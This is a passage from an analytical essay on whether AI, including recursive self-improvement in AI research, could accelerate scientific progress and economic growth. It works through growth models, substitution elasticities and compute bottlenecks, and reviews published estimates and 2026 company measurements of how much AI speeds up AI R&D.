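|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | Just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

The sign of the exponent on L determines whether there is a ceiling. Below an elasticity of 1, the exponent is negative, so the thinking term shrinks towards zero as L grows, leaving only the experiment term. Above 1, the exponent is positive and the thinking term grows without limit. Thinking could then replace experiments altogether, which seems right for number theory but wrong for toxicology. At exactly 1, with equal weights, the function is the square root of LK, which also has no ceiling, but research would still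 produce nothing without experiments.

When there is a ceiling, it rises in proportion to experimental resources. With an elasticity of 0.5, a thousand times the thinking would less than double research effort. With ten times the laboratories as well, research effort would increase almost 20-fold. The pace of a field with superintelligent researchers could therefore depend mostly on how fast they, or the people working for them, can build laboratories.

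This elasticity may be the most important unknown number in the argument. The few direct estimates come from AI laboratories and disagree, and nobody has a reliable figure for medicine or materials science. The elasticity probably also changes over time. If AI finds ways around shortages of other inputs over the years, as Amodei expects, a measurement in the first month would understate how far thinking can eventually replace experiments.

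### Weak links in the economy

The economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians today as it did in Beethoven's time, while factories need far fewer workers for the same output. Playing the music therefore keeps getting more expensive compared with making goods. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) applies this idea to AI and suggests that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve", however good we are at everything else.

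Charles Jones, who co-wrote the research productivity study with Bloom, has since developed this into an argument about "weak links". In an essay with the same title as his talk, he notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

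Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines could do some of the economy's tasks in unlimited amounts and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now make up a share s of the economy, output would be multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

where σ is now the elasticity between different tasks. The table shows the gain in output for software, which is about 2 per cent of the American economy, and for all cognitive work, which they put at a third.

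| Elasticity | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would make the economy slightly less than 20 per cent larger. This is weak evidence against expecting much from ASI, because the calculation leaves out everything that unlimited thinkers would invent, such as robots that could do the physical work. It estimates the immediate gain from more thinking, and we can learn little from it about innovation.

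The evidence for a low elasticity is fairly good for the economy as a whole. Published estimates for machines and workers range from about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits, because the estimates include the effect of machines taking over tasks from people. They also point out that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, although computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, that share should have grown as computers got cheaper.

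None of these figures concerns thinking and experiments in research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy, so it also has an elasticity of 0.3. This simplifies the model, but there is no obvious reason why the elasticity should be the same for discovering a drug as for running a supermarket.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the American private sector would have missed 87 per cent of its later growth in productivity, meaning output from given amounts of labour and capital. Most of the gains came from giving machines new tasks and then improving the machines. This suggests that a weak link matters less if machines can eventually take it over. The 87 per cent figure is uncertain, however, because Jones and Tonetti identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a method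 they call "heroic".

### How fast growth could rise

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which automation and new ideas each lead to more of the other. If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6 per cent by 2040.

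The result after that depends on whether people must always do some of the tasks. If 5 per cent of tasks stay with people forever and machines do the other 95 per cent in unlimited amounts, output rises about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, such as looking after a confused patient at night. If machines eventually do everything, income in the faster scenario becomes infinite before 2060. Real income can't be infinite, so the model must stop applying before then. In the model, weak links delay rapid growth but don't necessarily prevent it.

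These simulations support the case for ASI more than Jones's reputation as a sceptic suggests. An ASI would by definition be better than people at choosing which hypothesis to test, and with good enough robots it could do the physical tasks too. In the model, that would remove the last weak links. The model can't predict when this will happen, and it leaves out processes that take time no matter who does the work, such as growing a tree.

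The results are also sensitive to the details. The draft put growth in 2040 at 9.6 per cent in the faster scenario, but Jones showed 13 per cent in his talk in May, five weeks after the draft's date. An economy growing at 13 per cent a year doubles in under six years, compared with about 35 years at 2 per cent, the United States' average over a century and a half.

Readers have drawn different conclusions from this work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds strong reasons in Jones's essay to expect only a small effect on growth for now, even if AI improves very rapidly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most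 of the disagreement between these two groups to how seriously they take weak links.

But the 30 per cent forecast could be right even if weak links slow growth. Someone could accept an elasticity of 0.3 and still expect very fast growth if they think machines will soon do nearly every task. When that will happen depends on progress in AI and robotics, which economic history is of limited help in predicting.

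Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu were more cautious in their 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, which examined whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Their main argument in favour starts from the fact that everyone can use the same idea, so an economy that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as much with the knowledge it already has. The extra workers also have new ideas, so output more than doubles. People can't manufacture more people when they get richer, but they could build more computers to run AI workers, which would produce the wealth to build still more.

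"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour across the board, but that high confidence is unwarranted. It lists several open questions, including regulation, physical bottlenecks in production and the pace of automation. This conclusion seems about right, because the case for explosive growth depends on the share of work that AI can take over, and no economy has come close enough to full automation for anyone to measure its effects.

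### A century in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They base this on the growth in AI research effort. According to Genewein and colleagues, the pair estimate that the number of AI systems companies can run grows about 25-fold a year. The number of human researchers grows by only a few per cent a year.

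We can use the idea production function to work out how much research effort this would take. If effort jumps to a new level and stays there, knowledge after t years is

$$A(t) = (1 + \beta \, m \, g \, t)^{1/\beta}$$

where knowledge starts at 1, g is its growth rate before the jump, and m is how many times faster it grows just after the jump. Jones and Tonetti start with a growth rate of 1 per cent. A century at that rate would multiply knowledge by 2.7. To achieve this in ten years with a β of 3, m has to be about 63. If λ is 1, this means 63 times as much research effort. With a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1.5, which fit the historical record equally well, it means about 530 times as much.

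Both increases are possible within two years if AI research effort grows 25-fold a year and starts out equal to human research effort. Rising difficulty and the duplication penalty are therefore unlikely to prevent a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse have a strong case on this point, even if the growth rate they use is several times too high.

But a shortage of experiments could prevent it. The next table shows how much progress ten years would bring, measured in years of growth at 1 per cent, if thinking is unlimited, experimental resources are fixed, the weights are equal, λ is 1 and β is 3.

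| Elasticity between thinking and experiments | Progress in ten years |
|---|---|
| No extra thinking | 9 years |
| 0.3 | 11 years |
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 0.75 | 41 years |
| 1 or more | No limit in the formula |

Without extra thinking, ten years bring slightly less than ten years' worth of progress, because research gets harder while effort stays the same. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, even unlimited thinking adds only about two and a half years of progress. With an elasticity of 0.5, the world would need about 31 times as many experimental resources from the start of the decade to make a century's worth of progress in those ten years.

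A defender of MacAskill and Moorhouse could answer that superintelligent researchers would build more laboratories and get more out of each experiment. This is plausible over ten years, and a single elasticity can't represent every way of designing better experiments. But laboratories take time to build, and those that open in the eighth year would add little to the decade's progress. A century of progress in a decade therefore seems most likely in fields that need few new experiments, or where AI can run them on computers.

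### How quickly people adopt inventions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with the optimists mainly about what happens after an invention. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption can move only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change, so the economic effects of AI will probably take decades.

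One of their examples is the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the central steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Jones similarly notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the robot races of 2005.

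The delay between an invention and its widespread use matters here, but the idea production function doesn't include it. Historians can measure this delay quite well for past technologies, but it is much less clear whether the same delays would apply to a company run by AI systems, which could design a new factory around the latest invention without retraining anyone. Such a company would still need land, planning permission and customers, so some of the delay would remain.

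Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about adoption even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about discovery. Suppose AI systems worked out in ten years how to build every type of bridge, battery and heat pump that people would otherwise have developed by 2130. Most homeowners would still replace their heating only when the old system broke down.

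## When the research is on AI itself

AI research can improve the researchers themselves when they are AI systems, whereas a chemist who invents a better glue does not become a faster chemist. If an AI system finds a way to run AI systems on half the computing power, its owners can run twice as many copies on the same machines, and all of them can look for the next improvement. This loop is called recursive improvement, and Good expected it to lead to an "intelligence explosion". It could outweigh the diminishing returns that slow other fields, but only if each improvement increases research effort more than it increases the difficulty of finding the next one.

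### Solomonoff's infinity point

Genewein and colleagues credit the American researcher Ray Solomonoff with first discussing how self-improving AI could lead to infinite growth in a finite time. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the price of computing power, which halved about every four years. He assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the price would therefore halve every two years. Cheaper computers would pay for more artificial scientists, who would make the price fall faster still. With one letter changed, his equations are

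$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x \qquad\qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = k\,c$$

- c is the size of the computer science community, which starts at 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1.
- R is the yearly spending on artificial scientists. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much thinking as the whole human community provides.
- k is about 0.17, which makes x double every four years as long as c stays at 1.

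If R is 0.1, c becomes infinite after about 11 years. Spending a tenth as much only roughly doubles the wait.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million, and the 11 years could begin. He didn't take the infinity literally, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped applying. But he thought the community could easily grow a hundredfold in that time. He compared the effect to receiving a century of inventions, from relativity to the laser, in one year.

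In his equations, research never gets harder. The same number of scientists can halve the price every four years forever, which means that β is 0 and λ is 1. But chip research has become harder, and keeping up the pace has taken 18 times as many researchers. In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that λ might be above 1, which would turn the duplication penalty into a bonus. He expected a machine with many times the capacity of one brain to achieve far more than an equivalent number of separate scientists, because its parts could share their thoughts in full.

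### Faster machines and cleverer machines

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separates a "speed explosion" from another idea that Solomonoff's successors often confused with it. In a speed explosion, AI systems design the processors they run on. If each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own time, the first takes two calendar years, the second one year and the third six months, and all the doublings together fit into four years.

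An intelligence explosion is a growth in ability rather than speed, and either could happen without the other. A mediocre machine could run faster and faster without producing better designs, while a series of increasingly capable machines could each take a decade to design the next. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed and intelligence, but he sees no reason to think human brains are close to the limits.

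The intelligence explosion depends on what David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent better than its human designers. If every later machine is 10 per cent better than the one before, the fiftieth is over a hundred times as good as the human designers. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent better than they are.

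Chalmers thinks the most promising way to resist the argument is to doubt this thesis. Such doubt seems reasonable, because nobody has observed even a short series of machines designing their successors without people. Like Good's inference, the thesis leaves open how long each design takes.

### The view from inside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the mathematical definition of intelligence, asked what a speed explosion would be like for those taking part. He imagined a society of minds in a computer simulation. If faster hardware sped up the minds and their simulated surroundings equally, the minds would notice no change within the simulation, but if they could see the real world, it would appear to slow down.

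This slowdown would be a serious nuisance for machines doing research. To a researcher who thinks fifty times as fast as a person, a week-long experiment seems to take almost a year. Hutter concluded that such a mind reasons more carefully before each decision but receives less new information per hour of its own thought. The drug trials and fruit trees discussed earlier present the same problem, but AI research is less affected because many of its experiments run on computers.

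Hutter also pointed out that extra speed can stop helping. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, a machine could learn the best strategy and after that would never play better, however fast it became. No agent can score higher than AIXI on his measure, so intelligence in this sense has an upper limit. He doubted that people are close to the limit but couldn't rule it out.

He thought an intelligence explosion was implausible if computing power stayed fixed, even with better algorithms. He gave little argument for this, and algorithms have improved a great deal since. By 2026, training a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took about 700 times less computation than it had in 2019. But companies were also buying far more computers during those years, so these gains don't show what would happen if computing power stayed fixed.

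### When the loop speeds up

The idea production function shows when recursive improvement leads to acceleration. In AI research, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a given amount of computing power achieves. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of computers stays the same. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers the computers can run, so research effort S grows in proportion to A. If we put A in place of S and let θ absorb the constant, we get

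$$\text{growth of } A = \theta \, A^{\lambda} \, A^{-\beta} = \theta \, A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers contribute more than rising difficulty takes away. Each doubling takes 2 to the power of −(λ − β) times as long as the one before, or about 87 per cent as long if λ − β is 0.2.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient.

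| λ − β | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time until A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 years | 2 years |
| 0.2 | 87% | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 0 | 100% | 10 years | Never |
| −0.2 | 115% | 20 years | Never |
| −1 | 200% | 1,023 years | Never |

Small differences in λ and β matter a lot over ten doublings but much less over the first two or three. A company's researchers might therefore be unable to tell whether it is in the second row or the fourth.

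The ratio of λ to β determines whether the condition holds. For the economy as a whole, λ/β is about one third, so a loop of this kind would fade. Estimates for AI software are higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of λ/β range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Over that range, each doubling takes 89 to 72 per cent as long as the last if λ is 1, and 94 to 85 per cent as long if λ is 0.5.

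Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They found that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. If so, the first systems able to do all AI research could produce much better ones within months, without adding computers.

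These estimates depend on what counts as research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include computing power for experiments as well as staff. They estimate that computing power, staff and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. The ratio of growth in efficiency to growth in research effort is therefore about 1, the border between acceleration and fading.

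### What the condition leaves out

The formula leaves out the time needed to train a new model. In the row for 0.2, the eleventh doubling takes only three months, but training a large model can take months. Some improvements, such as a better way to run an existing model, need no retraining, but a loop that needs a new model each time can't go faster than the training.

It also treats λ and β as constant, although the easiest improvements may come first. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, however many researchers work on it. Conversely, the formula includes only the number of AI researchers, but each new generation may also be smarter, which would make research effort grow faster than A.

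The philosopher David Thorstad is a leading critic of the idea that AI will improve itself explosively. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* separates the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate from the claim that this growth will lead to a break in human history. The distinction is useful because the first claim can be true without the second. If growth accelerated for three doublings and then slowed, the first claim would hold for a while, but very little might change outside the AI companies.

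Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad, call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. Such growth would reach infinity in a finite time. Growth in nature usually follows an S-shaped curve, as when bacteria in a dish multiply quickly until they run short of food. This is a good reason to reject infinite growth, but we can't infer from it when the curve will flatten, and Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows where that point lies for automated AI research. If it came after efficiency had doubled twenty times, AI systems would by then be about a million times as efficient.

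### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

The most important omission may be experiments. AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which requires computers, and the loop multiplies thinking without adding any. The outcome then depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power, which is how easily one can replace the other.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for each case. In the table, γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power in research.

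| Elasticity between thinking and computing | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so research gets easier as it advances |

They find a negative β implausible, because it would let human researchers set off an explosion without AI. So if the elasticity is below 1, a loop that relies only on better software will almost certainly die out.

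Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and they measured how much more computing the companies used per employee in response. They found an elasticity of 2.58, which means that thinking can replace computing fairly easily.

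They then repeated the estimate, but instead of the amount of computing power, they used the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. Models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, more thinking would achieve nothing without more experiments.

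Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, nine times as much as the final training runs. If the true ratio stayed constant, getting its value wrong would not affect the results, but if it changed over time, both results would be distorted. The second would be distorted more, because it in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

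The pace of AI research depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. If a test on a model a thousandth of the size reliably shows which ideas will work, researchers can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-size test. They can't do this if many ideas work only at full size. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* treats the need for larger experiments as unknown.

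AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggested that abundant AI workers could get more from the same computers by removing subtle bugs, watching every experiment and stopping the hopeless ones early, or concentrating on improvements that need no large experiments. Some expected only a small effect. Overall, the researchers thought progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed how uncertain they were.

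### The slow corporation

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland approach the question with a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, published on the AI Futures Project's blog in 2025. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | One week | One year | 50 years |
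| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Today's mixture | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one year. Most people would expect SlowCorp, which has only a week, to achieve very little. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp, which has a year, could do as much as SlowCorp in a tenth of that time or less. He argues that if losing that much time and talent slows research at least tenfold, gaining as much should speed it up by a similar factor. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speedup of about 20 times.

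The obvious objection is that losses and gains needn't be symmetrical. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat field, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. In the formula from the last section, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, cutting thinking to a fiftieth reduces research effort to about a twenty-fifth, while fifty times the thinking less than doubles it. With an elasticity of 1, research effort falls or rises by a factor of about 7. So the thought experiment relies on an assumption about the elasticity, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from data.

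Greenblatt and Lifland reply that computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, which makes it unlikely that research works only if thinking and computing are mixed in a narrow range of proportions. The growth is evidence that more computing kept helping, but nobody has tried multiplying the thinking while the computing stays fixed.

In their other, more interesting reply, they imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as we do and have the same computers. The aliens could use the same objection to argue that researchers as fast as humans would hardly help them, and they would be wrong if we are right about SlowCorp. We can't tell from our own position whether we are like these aliens. This is a good answer to anyone certain that extra thinking is useless, but it doesn't support a particular figure such as 20.

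### What the companies measured in 2026

Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from the companies that sell it. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May 2026, and that engineers merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. They also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. The model Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

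Eight times as much code does not mean research is eight times as fast. If coding used to take 40 per cent of a researcher's time, doing it eight times as fast would make the whole job only about 1.5 times as fast. But researchers may also take on projects that used to require too much programming. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

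Claude also made training code run about 52 times as fast in one of Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress. These results are compatible because a programming test has a clear score and gives quick feedback, while the company's overall progress also depends on choosing good problems and waiting for experiments.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. This growth is striking even if the exact level is doubtful, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The work Claude leads may also be easier than the rest.

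In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, so the name "intern" seems fair. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

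In one of the few independent tests, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and researchers may judge a rival version of their own work harshly. Still, the result fits the companies' figures, in which programming is further advanced than judgement.

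| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Anthropic, with its own models as raters | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% |
| Anthropic | Speed-up of training code in a test | About 52 times |
| Anthropic | Overall rate of progress | No sustained doubling |
| OpenAI | Successful tasks of four to eight hours that needed human intervention | Over half |
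| Kirgis and colleagues | Agents' results that the original authors accepted | 0 of 2 |

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop can already sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if people added no more staff or computers. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their condition is

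$$r \times e \times 6.5 > 1$$

- r is the return to research, the same ratio of λ to β as before, which they take to be 1.
- e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index.
- 6.5 links the index to algorithmic efficiency. It implies that doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.

The loop sustains itself if e is above about 0.15, meaning that each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent. At that threshold, doubling efficiency also doubles research effort, as in the simple formula.

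For the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. They compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half. To reach 15 per cent a point, Claude would have had to make the staff about nine times as productive.

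Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion, because each point would add only about 4 per cent if the true gain were twofold.

The threshold is uncertain, however. If the return to research were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, each point would need to add only 8 per cent, and a fourfold gain would be enough. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests its researchers found the latest models much more useful than earlier ones.

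We can't tell from how fast AI is improving whether each improvement will lead to larger ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI progress speeds up AI research with how quickly that research gets harder. It calls the result a reproduction number, like the number that shows whether an epidemic will spread. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones later. A company could pass that point before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an epidemic starts with a few cases. Progress can also be very fast when the number is below 1, for instance because investors are paying for more computers.

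### Money, missing skills and narrow progress

Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these produce better AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add up the strengths of such loops in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, so several weak loops can sustain an acceleration together. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths have to total more than 1. With a return to research of 1 and a gain of 9 per cent a point, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to add more than 0.44. The economic loops probably work more slowly, because a chip factory takes years to build and local opposition can stop a data centre.

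*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between progress that makes AI workers cheaper and progress that lets them take over more tasks. If people still have to do some of the work, there is a limit to how much cheaper workers can speed up research. Suppose only humans can do tasks that make up 20 per cent of research, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited AI labour would make research five times as productive. If AI learned to do half of those remaining tasks, the limit would rise to ten times. The model leaves out experiments, so the real limit could be lower.

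Uneven skills can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose two steps in training a model cost 50 dollars each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from 100 dollars to 50.50, so training is almost twice as efficient. Further work on the cheaper step can then save at most another 50 cents, so progress depends on the step that AI can't improve.

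In a survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters considered a large acceleration possible but unlikely. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, whether through better algorithms or more computers. The median answer was 20 per cent among eight AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. When they assumed that AI did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' hardly changed. The groups were small and the survey is more than a year old, so the numbers are only a rough guide to opinion.

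Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might do little for other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The acceleration requires only narrow abilities. They expect it to help most where computers can quickly check the results, as in software, mathematics and games. A system that got better at making AI cheaper to run might be no better at planning a drug trial, because it would have had little data to learn from. Narrow progress could still spread if the system discovered, for example, a method that let AI learn a new job from a few examples. Drug researchers would then benefit too, although their patients would still take as long to respond to treatment.
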